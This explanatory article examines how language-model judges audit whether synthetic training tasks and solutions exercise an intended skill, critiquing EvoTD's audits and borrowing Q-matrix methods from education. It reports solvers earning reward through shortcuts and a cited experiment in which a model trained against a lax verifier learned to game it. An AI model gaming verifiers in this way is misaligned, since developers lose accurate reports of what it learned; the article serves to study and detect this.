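# Using language-model judges to check that synthetic reasoning tasks and their solutions exercise the intended skill

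## Why a correct answer does not show that a skill was used

Large language models get much of their ability in mathematics and programming from a late stage of training in which they attempt problems and a program checks the answers. Other models now write many of these problems, often with a label that names the technique each problem should exercise. Developers rely on these labels to decide what to generate next and to describe what a model has practised. A correct answer does not confirm the label, because the model may have used an easier method that avoids the technique. Some developers therefore give the problem, or a finished solution, to another language model, called the judge, and ask it about the method.

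### How the training works

Researchers usually generate problems with models to save money. Reinforcement learning needs many hard problems with checkable answers, and *Agentic Proposing* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as too expensive and too hard to scale. So one model, the proposer, writes the tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them and learns from the results. In *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the main proposer is OpenAI's o4-mini and the solvers are open models with three to eight billion parameters.

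In *BenchEvolver* (2026), a proposer first writes a reference solution, then derives a problem statement and hidden tests from it, running the solution to get the expected outputs. Ye and colleagues build each task from a program, an input and the output that a Python interpreter returns, then hide one of the three and ask the solver for it. They vary the skill a task requires, such as binary search, independently of its scale, such as input size.

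Suppose someone asks a proposer for a binary-search task, and it writes one in which a program must find the position of each queried number in a sorted list of distinct numbers. Binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats, so it needs at most 18 looks in a list of 200,000 entries. If no test list has more than eight entries, however, binary search needs up to four looks and a program that checks every value from left to right needs up to eight. No practical time limit separates the two, so both programs pass.

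The solver makes several attempts at a task. Each complete attempt, with its reasoning, code, tool calls and answer, is a rollout. A verifier, here a test suite, marks each rollout right or wrong, and that mark is the reward. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define as training against automatically checkable signals instead of a model of human preferences. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of a task's rollouts, not the methods behind their answers. It scores each answer against the average reward of its group and reinforces the answers above that average (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026).

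Suppose the solver produces eight rollouts on the short-list task. Four scan the list, and all of them pass. The other four try binary search, and two of these fail because of an off-by-one error at a boundary. The average reward is 6/8, or 0.75, so each passing rollout scores +0.25 and each failing one −0.75. The scores for the scans add up to +1, while those for the binary searches add up to 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1. On balance, the binary-search task has pushed the solver towards scanning.

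A filter on difficulty would not catch this. Ye and colleagues keep a task only if the current solver passes it sometimes but not always, and six passes out of eight qualifies. (They audit the skill separately, with a language model.)

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, produced a similar effect in a controlled experiment. Their tasks describe some trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One verifier checked only whether the output gave the listed trains their correct labels, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, so such a list failed but a real rule still passed. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one against each verifier. Midway through training, the model trained with the lax verifier began to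 earn more reward than it would have earned under renaming, and the gap kept widening. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment isolates the verifier as the cause, but it covers only one family of logic puzzles.

How much this matters depends partly on whether RLVR gives models new abilities, which is still disputed. Tu and colleagues review evidence that it mostly sharpens a model's choice among things it could already do, and other evidence that long, carefully designed training adds new abilities. If RLVR mostly affects that choice, the problem of labels gets worse, because a solver that can already both scan and search gains little from the task except a preference between them, and the reward determines that preference.

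### Two questions, four combinations

A task audit checks whether a task requires its target skill, while a rollout audit checks whether a particular correct rollout used it. *SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does both for skill files, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It audits a task by running it with and without the files and comparing the scores. It audits a successful rollout by having a language model confirm that the agent consulted each file before the action that file should guide, and that the file affected what the agent did. The two audits can give different answers, and each combination affects training differently.

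In the first case, the task requires the skill and the rollout uses it. If each list in the search task has 200,000 entries and 200,000 queries, scanning may take 40 billion comparisons, while binary search takes at most 3.6 million. A time limit of a few seconds therefore fails the scan. The solver earns the reward by using binary search, and the label describes the skill it practised.

A solver may also write a binary search for a list of eight entries, even though a scan would work. A developer who wants worked examples for another model to imitate could reasonably keep that rollout. But the short-list task doesn't reliably teach the skill through reinforcement learning, because a scan earns the same reward and is easier to get right.

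If a task does not require binary search and the rollout used a scan instead, training reinforces the scan, but the result is recorded as a success at binary search. This error can also affect which tasks are sampled later. When Jiao and colleagues train their proposer, they keep a running proficiency score for each skill category, updated from its pass rate, and sample categories roughly in inverse proportion to that score. A category at 0.9 comes up about a third as often as one at 0.3. If the same rule were applied to a solver, a run of successful scans would make binary search come up less often before the solver had learned it.

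In the remaining combination, the task is judged to require the skill, the rollout is judged not to have used it, and the verifier passes the rollout anyway. These results should not occur together, so something earlier in the process must be wrong. The code may be faulty in a way the tests miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such errors are not random noise, since they belong to particular tasks, persist across attempts and always favour wrong code. The solver may also have remembered the answer or found it somewhere in its environment. Or the task audit may have been mistaken. On the long lists, for example, a program can store every value with its position in a lookup table and answer each query in about one step, without any halving. That rollout is fast and correct, which shows that the task did not need binary search. In all these cases, training reinforces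 whatever method was rewarded, and an auditor should investigate before trusting either verdict.

The scan is a different problem from faulty code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concerns responses that satisfy the verifier but fail the intended task, and a better verifier would reject those. The scan's answers are correct, so even a test suite with no errors would pass it on the short lists.

### Why the verifier cannot settle either question

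A test suite compares outputs, and different methods can give identical outputs. *BenchEvolver* uses this to check new competitive-programming tasks. It has a model write a slow brute-force program from the statement alone, then compares its outputs with the reference solution's. Agreement is evidence that the task is sound because the two programs need not share a method. For the same reason, a solver's correct outputs do not show which method it used.

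Time limits recover some of the missing information if the tests are demanding enough, but often they are not. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a "slow positive" rate of 46% and acknowledges that its evaluation can accept correct but slow programs because it lacks long test cases. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites the same figure for CodeContests, a collection of programming problems: 46% of the programs that pass its tests are correct but too inefficient for the human-written tests. Larger test inputs alone may not help. He and colleagues give the example of summing the distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately runs quickly on large random trees, because they are shallow, but slowly on a large tree shaped like a long chain.

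Even excellent tests rule out only slow methods, and the lookup table passes the long-list task. A proposer could instead ask for the smallest entry that is no smaller than the query. This defeats a simple lookup, but a program can still sort the queries and walk once through both lists. Each change to the task rules out one shortcut, whereas a task *requires* a skill only if every possible solution uses it, and a verifier runs one solution at a time. Helff and colleagues could build their renaming check because they knew which shortcut they wanted to exclude. Checking is usually harder in mathematics, where the verifier may receive only a final number and has no running time to inspect.

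A language-model judge can read the problem statement to look for a simpler solution, or read the code to see whether the loop halves an interval or steps through it. People can do this too, and probably should for a few hundred solutions, but Tan and colleagues kept 27,164 rollouts after filtering. Using a model adds another source of error. The judge may miss the lookup table, as the proposer did, or accept a comment that labels a linear scan "binary search".

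### How this differs from grading answers or steps

Most people who use a language model as a grader ask it whether an answer is right. A stricter grader checks whether each step of the reasoning is valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both checks from a third, which is whether the solution used the skill the problem was meant to test. In its simplest example, the solver is expected to derive the roots of a quadratic equation with the formula, but instead tries numbers until some fit. The answer is right, and each substitution may be correct too.

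A harder example from their audit asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. A judge checking individual steps would find little wrong. Ren and colleagues count the solution as a shortcut because a local numerical search replaced the number-theoretic derivation they say the problem was meant to elicit. One could fairly reply that estimating and searching is a sensible way to find six consecutive primes. This disagreement is about the problem's purpose, so resolving it requires someone to specify which methods count, rather than a closer inspection of the steps.

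A wrong answer likewise does not show that the skill went unused. For example, a solver can write a binary search but fail the tests because it gets a boundary wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore hide the reference answer and the correctness mark from their judge, so that it does not automatically treat wrong answers as shortcuts. Tu and colleagues discuss a stricter score for mathematics that requires both a correct answer and a valid chain of reasoning, but that score also does not show whether the chain used any particular technique.

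Models can often reach a correct answer without using the intended method. Across eleven models on competition and research-level science problems, Ren and colleagues' judges classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers as shortcuts. Many of these problems were very hard. On easy textbook problems, shortcuts made up only 2.2% of all solutions. These figures come from benchmark questions and do not carry over to synthetic training tasks, where the rate will depend on how well the proposer prevented shortcuts.

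### Where the practice came from

Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied feedback on the individual steps of mathematical solutions rather than only the final answer. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a topic such as sewing that displayed a random set of skills, such as metaphor and modus ponens, and had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 award a point for each skill. LLaMA-2 favoured smaller models from its own family, some chatbots gained points by simply naming the skill, and five human graders disagreed with each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, Shah and colleagues (2024) had models write questions around random pairs of skills drawn from the MATH dataset. People screened the questions and edited 130 of the 210 that survived. As evidence that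 the questions needed both skills, Shah and colleagues observed that a model's success rate on them was close to the square of its rate on MATH. GPT-4 Omni, for example, scored 77.5% on MATH and 60.3% on the new questions, and 0.775 squared is 0.601. One would expect this if a typical question needed two separate skills, but it cannot identify the individual questions that needed only one.

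## A published audit, step by step: EvoTD

Ye and colleagues publish the skill list for their method, EvoTD (Evolutionary Task Discovery), along with their instructions to each model and the counts from two audits, so a reader can follow a task from its label to the verdict. In the first audit, a judge accepted 93% of the tasks that combine several skills. In the second, it found every listed skill in 87.4% of the correct programs that solvers wrote.

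### The skills and the tasks

The list has 56 skills in ten groups. To build it, Ye and colleagues gave the proposer a set of problems from a programming olympiad with their reference solutions, then had it name the techniques in each solution and merge the duplicates. Each skill has a one-sentence description.

As a check, EvoTD matched its skills to the tags on two programming-contest sites. All 56 matched a tag on Codeforces and 91.1% matched one on LeetCode, so programmers recognise the names. The skills still vary a lot in size, from integer division to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Some also overlap. Parametric search, for example, is described as a binary search over possible answers. The list also includes brute-force enumeration (trying every candidate), which is the shortcut an auditor would look for when checking many of the other skills.

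*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the three task types that EvoTD uses, which differ in what they hide from the solver. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In an induction task, EvoTD gives the solver a problem statement and some example inputs and outputs. The solver writes the program, and the verifier runs it on further examples that the solver has not seen.

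To make a binary-search task, the proposer receives the skill's name and description and writes a program with binary search as its main concept, plus one input. The program and input are enough for the first two task types. The proposer can then make the program harder, for instance by adding a stage, or combine several skills in one program, such as parametric search, a difference array and the area of a polygon. For a program-writing task, the proposer takes an existing program and writes a problem that the program would solve.

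Ye and colleagues tell the proposer to leave examples and constraints out of that problem statement. The solver therefore isn't told how long a list might be, and its own instructions only require a program that finishes within ten seconds. The proposer also has to write out the test inputs, so a list of 200,000 entries is unlikely. A scan from left to right will therefore probably pass a task labelled "binary search".

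If the solver fails all ten attempts at a program-writing task, the proposer writes three or four hints that move from a general intuition to a particular algorithm or data structure. A sample hint in the proposer's instructions recommends backtracking by name. A solver that follows such a hint shows that it can implement the technique, but not that it would have chosen it on its own.

### The three gates

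A candidate task enters training only if it passes three checks. In the first, Python must run the program without errors and within set limits, and for a program-writing task the reference program must also reproduce the example outputs.

The second check is whether the program uses the target skill. A model reads the program and the list of 56 skills, then names the program's main skill and any others it uses. The task passes if its target skill appears anywhere in that answer, so a program meant to be about binary search could pass even if binary search is only a minor helper. The proposer does this labelling, so in the main experiments o4-mini checks its own work. The published pseudocode also passes no skill to the check on program-writing tasks, so these tasks seem to inherit their labels from the underlying programs, without any check that the new problem statement still calls for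 the skill.

The third check is the difficulty filter, which requires both passes and failures among ten attempts by the current solver.

The search task with eight-entry lists can pass all three gates. The skill check shows only that one solution uses binary search, and none of the gates checks for other solutions.

The skill check takes little time. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode as the solver, it took 0.7 of the 57.7 hours in the published breakdown, or 1.2%, while training took 86.5%. Running the check five times would take 3.5 hours, still less than the 5.5 hours spent on the solver's trial attempts. With the base version of the model, which trains faster, the check took 2.7% of the time. A developer could add a second judge or longer verdicts without greatly extending the run.

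EvoTD generates about 3,142 candidates to get 2,000 tasks, a discard rate of 36.3%. Evol-Instruct, a rival method that asks a model to rewrite problems into harder ones, discards 63.4%. Ye and colleagues present the lower rate as evidence of efficiency, which seems fair, but it counts rejections from all three gates. The skill check may have rejected hundreds of candidates or hardly any, so we can't tell from the discard rate how strict that check is.

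### The task audit

In a separate audit of the combined-skill tasks, Ye and colleagues used a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They gave it the task and the names and descriptions of the skills, and it had to answer only Yes or No.

The judge was instructed to answer Yes only if every skill contributed substantially to the task and the skills interacted. It was to answer No if the task looked like separate exercises joined together, or if any skill was decorative or could be removed without changing the task much. It was also to ignore mentions of skills in the wording and consider whether solving the task required using the skills together. It accepted 313 of 337 tasks, or 93%.

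This is a better test than the skill gate, because asking whether a skill could be dropped is close to asking whether the task requires it. The answers can still differ. Removing the halving loop from a binary-search program changes the program a great deal, but a solver may not need the loop to get the answer. To find out, the judge would have to look for a different solution, and a Yes alone does not show whether it did.

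It is also unclear how the judge interpreted "solving". In the pseudocode, the step that combines skills creates only tasks in which the solver sees the program and has to predict an output or find an input. A judge could easily assess how the program works instead of what the solver has to do, and count all the skills as necessary because the program uses them all.

The 93% applies only to combined-skill tasks. The simpler tasks, each built around a single skill, did not go through this audit.

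### The rollout audit

The same judge then examined correct solutions to the program-writing tasks. It received the solver's code and the listed skills with their descriptions. It was instructed to answer Yes only if the core logic of the code used every listed skill, and No if the code took a different approach that happened to give the right output. It was also told to ignore routine code such as input handling and type annotations. The judge answered Yes for 1,371 of 1,568 solutions (87.4%).

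The other 197 rollouts may include programs that used some of the listed skills, since the judge answers No whether a program uses two of three skills or none. If the judge is right about one of these rollouts and the tests are sound, its task did not require every listed skill, because a correct program solved it without at least one. Ye and colleagues do not report going back to those tasks, although that would have been an easy way to find bad labels.

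Giving the judge only code makes some sense, because the code is what passed the tests, whereas a solver's account of its own method may be wrong. But without the problem statement, the judge had to guess which step the task was meant to exercise. Suppose a program uses binary search to insert numbers into a sorted list, then scans the list to answer each query. Whether it used the target skill depends on whether the task was meant to test the insertions or the queries.

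The more serious gap is that Ye and colleagues report no comparison between the judge and expert labels for either audit. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are therefore unknown, and readers can't correct the 87.4% for its errors. The true rate of skill use is lower if the judge missed many shortcuts, and higher if it rejected many unusual but genuine solutions.

There is some reason to suspect leniency. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 a very similar yes-or-no question about whether a piece of Java code implemented a named algorithm. They used code that people had already labelled, and binary search was one of the seven algorithms. They also tried a version with scores from 0 to 4. Even when only a 4 counted as acceptance, slightly under 70% of the acceptances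 by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 were correct. That figure is a lower bound, because some real implementations in the collection had no label.

The 70% should not be applied to EvoTD, because real implementations were rare in the Java collection. The larger part of that collection held 282 binary searches and 40,241 other methods. A judge that wrongly accepted only 1% of those other methods would produce about 400 false acceptances, more than the number of real binary searches. Most of EvoTD's correct programs probably use their listed skills, and its judge is a newer model. Still, Neumüller and colleagues give a reason to test this kind of judge for leniency before relying on it.

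The format of the verdicts makes such a test harder. A Yes verdict does not identify the lines where the skill appears, and a No verdict does not name the missing skill or describe the method that replaced it. An expert reviewing the 197 rejections would have to work out each program from scratch, and would not learn whether the judge had detected a real shortcut or misread the code.

The average may also hide large differences between skills. If the 1,568 rollouts were spread evenly over the 56 skills, each skill would have 28, and the 197 rejections could include every rollout for seven skills. Ye and colleagues give no breakdown that would rule out this extreme case. They also don't say which of their solvers wrote the programs, or at what stage of training. The stage matters because training can lead a solver to take shortcuts, which a sample from early in training would miss.

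### When the solver can see the program

Ye and colleagues did not audit rollouts in which the solver predicts an output or finds an input. They argue that skill use is "structurally guaranteed" in these tasks because the solver reasons over code that already contains the skill. According to their pseudocode, each program-writing task comes from a task of one of these two types, so the unaudited types make up at least half of the tasks EvoTD produces.

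As a counterexample, suppose the solver is given a binary-search program, the list 3, 8, 12, 19, 27, 31, 40, 56 and the query 31. It recognises the program as a search, reads along the list until it reaches 31, and answers 5, counting positions from zero. The answer is correct, but the solver found it with a linear scan, because nothing forced it to follow the code.

Tasks that ask for an input give the solver even more ways to avoid the intended skill. Zhao and colleagues accept any input that produces the required output, since several may do so. If a binary search program returns −1 for a missing number and the task gives −1 as the output, the solver can answer with an empty list and any query, which avoids the skill because the halving loop never runs. Zhao and colleagues noticed that responses grew longest on this type of task, as the model tried inputs until the output matched. Trial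 and error does not always avoid the skill, because a solver may trace the program carefully for every guess.

How often solvers do this is harder to establish. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs do. On competition problems, the share of outputs that models predicted correctly on the first try fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. Names make no difference to the steps of a program, so the drop suggests that models partly recognise familiar code instead of tracing it. (Strange names could also just make tracing harder.)

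Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, got a different result when they renamed variables. Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%, but most of the open models improved. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. The researchers made up to two altered versions of each program, which may have given the models an extra chance. Together, the renaming results are too mixed to support a firm conclusion.

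Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the reasoning behind correct predictions, which is closer to what EvoTD needs. The experts labelled each response three times without knowing which model had written it. They counted the reasoning as sound only if it correctly described how the program got from the input to the output. The reasoning was flawed in 0.2% of correct predictions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 3.0% of those by Qwen3-Coder, and 55.1% of those by a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

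EvoTD's solvers are small, and one of them is also a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The guarantee looks doubtful for a model like that, though it may come close to holding for the strongest models on tasks like these, assuming that their written reasoning reflects how they reached the answer and that they had not seen the programs in training. The 55.1% shows that a correct prediction from a small model is weak evidence that the model followed the code. It does not estimate EvoTD's shortcut rate, because a solver can reason badly without taking a shortcut, for example by making a mistake while tracing the code and still reaching the right output.

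Even a solver that traces every step of someone else's binary search doesn't have to decide that the list can be halved or work out where the boundaries go. Tracing fits EvoTD's description of a different skill, simulation, which means carrying out step-by-step changes according to rules. Whether it also counts as practice in binary search depends on what the label is meant to cover, which a one-sentence description of the algorithm doesn't specify.

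## Writing down the skill, the accepted methods and the shortcuts

Two auditors who have only the label "binary search" may judge a doubtful case differently. One may accept a call to a library's search function, while the other insists on a hand-written loop. An audit should therefore begin with a written standard specific enough that two people who apply it separately will usually agree. The standard should identify the step the task tests, the methods that count as using the skill at that step, and the known shortcuts.

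### What makes a solution a shortcut

Ren and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its answer is correct but an essential step uses a method that experts would not accept as exercising the capability the problem targets. The reference solution is only one of the accepted methods.

They apply the definition through three questions:

- Does the method replace the step that the problem should test? Guessing an incidental value along the way is not enough.
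- Does it bypass the target skill, or is it another legitimate way of exercising it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Suppose a task asks for every two-digit number that equals twice the product of its digits, and the only answer is 36. Ana tests all 90 two-digit numbers. Ben tests them in order from 10 and stops at 36, leaving 63 numbers unchecked. Chloe writes the number as 10a + b and rearranges 10a + b = 2ab into b = 10a/(2a − 1). Since 2a − 1 shares no factor with a, it must divide 10, and since it is odd, it must be 1 or 5. If it were 1, b would be 10, which is not a digit. So 2a − 1 must be 5, which gives a = 3 and b = 6.

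If the target skill is exhaustive enumeration, Ana used it and Ben took a shortcut, because the task then tests whether the solver covers every case. If the target skill is divisibility, Ana took a shortcut, because she tested every number instead of reasoning about factors.

Ana's solution also raises a problem with the third question. Her check proves the answer, whatever skill the task was meant to test. The same is true of the six-primes problem, which Ren and colleagues class as a shortcut on all three counts. A number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes that multiply to the given number must be the answer. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about such cases. For a skill audit, it seems better to base the verdict on whether the method replaced the tested step and bypassed the skill, and to record separately whether the reasoning established the answer. Otherwise,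 scanning a sorted list could never count as a shortcut, because a scan always finds the right position.

### Why the technique alone does not decide

One of the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues list is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval around a root until the answer is precise enough. It is a shortcut when a problem calls for an exact derivation, but in the search task, repeated halving is the target skill. Likewise, calling a built-in sort is acceptable before a binary search but defeats the purpose of a task on writing merge sort. A list of banned techniques would get some of these cases wrong, so the standard has to tie each technique to a step.

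Ren and colleagues give two chemistry solutions that test candidate compounds. In the legitimate one, the model turned the data into an equation for the unknown masses before trying iron. It then checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other candidates. In the other, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked only that compound, without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). It should have used the measurement to find the answer, but used it only to confirm the compound it had recalled.

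They sort shortcuts into six categories:

- Numerical search: finding a value by bisection or repeated evaluation where the problem calls for a derivation.
- Enumeration: trying candidates, often stopping at the first that fits.
- Pattern guessing: extending a few cases into a general rule. One model saw 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed a formula based on the golden ratio.
- Formula guessing: assuming the form of a formula, then fitting or checking it.
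- Answer guessing: proposing a plausible answer and checking only that it is consistent with the data.
- Other: for example, asserting the decisive result or quietly solving a simpler problem.

The categories came from mathematics, and shortcuts in other subjects are spread less evenly across them. Formula guessing made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and answer guessing 60% of those in chemistry. An auditor of code would need a different list, perhaps including hard-coded outputs, precomputed tables and library calls that replace the tested step. Categories help people recognise shortcuts, but they are less dependable than the verdict on whether a solution takes a shortcut. When an early version of the judge and an expert both flagged a solution, they chose the same category only 48% of the time.

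The standard should also state when recall is acceptable. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of knowledge questions, even though those questions called for recall.

### Three meanings of "requires"

A task audit needs a definition of "requires". Ye and colleagues left the word undefined in their judge's instructions. It can mean that no other method exists, that no other method is feasible at the given input sizes, or that most solvers would use the skill. The last is a fact about solvers as much as about the task. The verdict on the search task changes with the meaning:

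| Version of the task | No other method exists | No other method is feasible | Most solvers would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find positions in lists of eight entries | No, a scan works | No, a scan is fast | No, if half of them scan |
| Find positions with 200,000 entries and 200,000 queries | No | No, a lookup table is fast | Probably |
| Same sizes, but find the smallest entry no smaller than each query, and answer each query before seeing the next | No | Probably, in Python | Probably |
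| Search a hidden list of 200,000 entries with at most 18 looks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third version, a program cannot sort the queries in advance. It could still jump ahead 450 entries at a time and then scan one block, which takes up to about 900 lookups per query, or 180 million in all. A C++ program might finish in about a second, while ordinary Python code would take far longer. "Feasible" therefore means little unless the standard specifies a programming language and a time limit.

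The hidden list comes closest to requiring the skill in the strict sense. With 17 looks, a program can search at most 131,071 entries, so the first of its 18 looks must leave no more than that on either side. If the verifier chooses the hidden values during the search so that lucky guesses fail, the program has to keep discarding a large part of the range.

Few tasks would pass an audit that used the strict meaning, and the popularity of a method can change as the solver learns. Feasibility is usually the most useful meaning for training, because the solver can earn the reward with any method that finishes in time.

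A skill label can also be ambiguous about whether it describes a type of task or a particular instance. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) discusses the subtraction 4 4/12 − 2. Experts label problems of this type as needing fraction subtraction, but a student can solve this one by subtracting 2 from 4 and leaving the fraction alone. A proposer that writes many tasks from one template creates the same ambiguity. Since the solver is rewarded on instances, the label should describe what each instance requires.

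### How finely to divide skills

If the intended skill is binary search, a broad label such as "searching a list" would allow a linear scan, while a very narrow one such as "binary search with an exclusive upper boundary" would count an ordinary variant as a shortcut. One workable rule is to split a skill only if its parts have different accepted methods and two people can tell them apart in a solution.

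Without some limit, a model produces too many skill labels. In *SkillEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for 9,523 test questions and produced 13,276 different names. Even after *SkillEval* grouped the names into 100 clusters, 36% of the clusters had fewer than ten questions, which is too few to calculate a useful shortcut rate.

Skills can also be organised as a tree, with those that often occur together in the same branch. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this to choose combinations for new training examples. Such a tree suits that purpose but is a poor guide to accepted methods. For example, sorting often accompanies binary search, but a program that only sorts does not perform a binary search.

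When a task lists several skills, the judge should give a verdict on each skill rather than one verdict on the whole list, as EvoTD does. Rates based on a single verdict are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of skills. If solvers use each skill 95% of the time, independently of the others, they use every listed skill in 90% of two-skill tasks but 77% of five-skill tasks. The standard can also mark which skills matter most. For the reading test in *Beyond retrofitting*, six teachers classified the skills behind each question as primary or secondary, and the researchers compared these judgments with students' accounts of their own thinking.

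Skill files need a separate definition of use. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the agent always sees a one-line description of each file and loads the full instructions only when the description matches its task. An agent could load a binary-search file and ignore it, or write a binary search from memory without opening the file. It could also run a script that comes with the instructions, which uses the file but gives no practice in writing the algorithm. Tan and colleagues check that an agent consulted a file and acted on it, but this does not show which technique the agent practised.

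### The item-by-skill table

Educational test designers have long had to decide which skills each question requires. They usually record this in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the question requires the skill. Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, describe the Q-matrix as a hypothesis. In their reading test, one question requires vocabulary and the ability to connect information, while the next requires only vocabulary.

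A common statistical model, DINA, assumes that a student needs every marked skill. A student who has them all answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and any other student does so with probability g. Although g is known as the "guessing" probability, it would also include students who used a method missing from the table, so an unexpectedly high g may be a sign of a shortcut.

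Some questions need more than one row because students can solve them by different methods. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, give the example of 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. A student can borrow from the whole number and calculate 3 16/12 − 2 7/12 = 1 9/12, or 1 3/4. Another can convert both numbers to improper fractions and calculate 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12, which is also 1 3/4. Both rows include subtracting and simplifying fractions, but only the first includes borrowing. The model sets η to 1 if the student has all the skills for at least one method.

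The same layout works for synthetic tasks, with one row for every feasible way to solve the task, including the shortcuts. A task requires a skill only if every row has a 1 in that skill's column. The accepted methods are the rows that use the target skill.

### Checking the table, and letting models fill it in

Researchers usually begin with experts. In Du, Shen and Ma (2026), *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, seven experts separately coded a reading test and reached a kappa of 0.569 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On one question, they disagreed over four possible skills, which discussion narrowed to two. Agreement on the whole test then rose to 0.833, but people tend to agree more after discussing their differences, so the earlier figure is a better guide to how well the definitions work on their own.

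Student answers provide another check. One method measures how well a set of skills separates students who are likely to succeed from those who are not, then picks the smallest set that does nearly as well as the full list. The threshold is often 95% of the full list's performance, which *Research on the Cognitive Diagnosis of Chinese Listening Comprehension Ability* acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. Answers also can't always show which table of the skills each question needs is correct, because different tables can predict exactly the same pattern of answers, as *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) points out.

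Zhang, Jin and Xue had language models fill in a table showing which of four skills each of 11 fraction problems requires. One model's table differed from the experts' on 8 of 44 entries but fitted the answers of 536 students about equally well. But the two tables gave 36% of the students different skill profiles.

When models filled in the table directly, they matched the experts' table on 87.7% of entries on average, and tables built from the models' labelled solution steps matched on 80.9%. But marking every skill as required would already match 72.7%, because the experts marked skills as required in 32 of the 44 entries. The models also produced different tables on repeated runs. Some disagreements may have been the experts' mistakes, though, since two statistical checks cast doubt on three of the experts' entries, and the models often left out two of those three.

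Reading tests seem to be harder. Fan and colleagues gave models the same training materials as human raters. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.63 against a validated table, better than all four human raters, while the other models scored between 0.12 and 0.33. In January 2026, newer models scored between 0.16 and 0.42. ChatGPT 5.2 marked vocabulary as required for none of the 20 questions, although the validated table marks it for 11. Its explanation was that no question "hinges on" uncommon words, which suggests that it treated "required" as "the main difficulty". Later models may do better, but the drop shows that a more capable model does not necessarily apply a standard as intended.

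Clearer instructions can help. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to match physics questions to common misconceptions. The models first relied on keywords, suggesting misconceptions about heat whenever a question mentioned temperature. The researchers then added explicit criteria, followed by worked examples from five physics-education specialists. GPT-5's final table of matches predicted students' answers better than the published expert table, although the researchers caution that a better fit does not prove a table valid. An auditor can likewise give the judge both rules and examples of difficult cases.

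### When a solver finds a better method

One objection to any written standard is that it may penalise clever solvers. If the target skill is enumeration, Chloe's algebra counts as a shortcut, although many teachers would prefer it to testing 90 numbers.

It helps to keep the set of accepted methods open. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to prove theorems. When a proof uses a different but valid method, its grader matches the steps to parts of the marking scheme with the same logical role and awards the points. An auditor could likewise give credit to an unfamiliar search algorithm that discards most of the list at each step.

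That does not help Chloe, because her method never enumerates anything, and adding it to the accepted methods would make the label false. The better reply is that a skill verdict is not a judgment of quality. The standard can have a separate entry for valid solutions that use a different skill, so that nobody mistakes them for guesses. Developers can decide later how to reward them.

An open set of accepted methods still needs some control, because a judge that can add methods on its own may end up accepting every solution. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade law exams, recommends that the examiner write or approve the marking scheme before grading, include separate paths for alternative answers, and track versions. For a skill audit, this means a person should approve each new method, and the judge should then re-examine earlier solutions that used it.

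A standard for the version of the search task with one query at a time might look like this:

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Tested step | Finding where each query belongs in the sorted list |
| Accepted methods | Any search that uses each comparison to discard a large share of the remaining entries, including a search tree |
| Shortcuts | Scanning in order, or jumping ahead in fixed blocks |
| Allowed at other steps | Sorting, scanning and library calls |
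| Library search function | Counts as choosing binary search, but not as implementing it |
| "Requires" | No other method finishes within five seconds in Python at the stated sizes |
| Unlisted method | Record it as unresolved and ask a person |

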